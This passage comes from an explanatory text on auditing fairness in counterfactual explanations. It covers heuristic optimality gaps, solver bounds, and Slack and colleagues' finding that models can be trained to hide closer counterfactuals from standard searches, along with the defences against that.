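where τ (tau) is the largest difference that the auditor will tolerate. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) instead measures each person's burden as the cost of the cheapest action in a causal model, which is closer to real effort.

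With either measure, an auditor who uses a heuristic compares the distances it returns, which include its optimality gaps. If the gaps differ between groups, the comparison can overstate or understate the difference between the groups' minimum distances.

| | True average, A | True average, B | Returned average, A | Returned average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic invents a difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
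| The heuristic hides a difference | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Such differences can arise without bad intent. For example, a generator that looks up the nearest approved person will tend to return more distant counterfactuals for a group with few people in the records. The comparison can also be distorted if the generator fails more often for one group than for another.

The auditor does not always need exact distances. Suppose a solver stops early but proves that the average distance for group A lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and the average for group B between 1.4 and 1.6. Group B then has the heavier burden, by at least 0.2. An ordinary heuristic gives only the upper end of each range, which is not enough to show a difference.

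An organisation can also create misleading gaps on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be trained so that common search methods suggest changes of similar size to two groups, although much smaller changes would be enough for one of them. The methods they tested, including Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, can all settle in a local minimum. With the manipulated model, a search that starts from a person's true data ends at a distant counterfactual, while a search that starts a tiny step away finds a near one. In one loan example, changing men's age by half a year before searching was enough to reveal much closer counterfactuals for them. An auditor who ran the standard search would see equal treatment, and the organisation could quietly offer the closer counterfactuals to the group it favoured. Across datasets on credit and violent crime, the hidden counterfactuals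 were between 2 and 20 times closer, and the models were as accurate as before.

Slack and colleagues found that downhill searches were harder to manipulate when the auditor started them from slightly randomised points or let them change fewer features, or when the model was simpler. They note that MACE is outside the family of methods they studied. An exact method should expose this trick, because it would find the near counterfactual wherever the search began.

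Even if the counterfactuals for two groups were equally distant on average, one group might find the changes harder to make. If employers are slower to give its members raises, they will find it harder to reach an income of £41,000, and an auditor would need evidence about their working lives to discover that.
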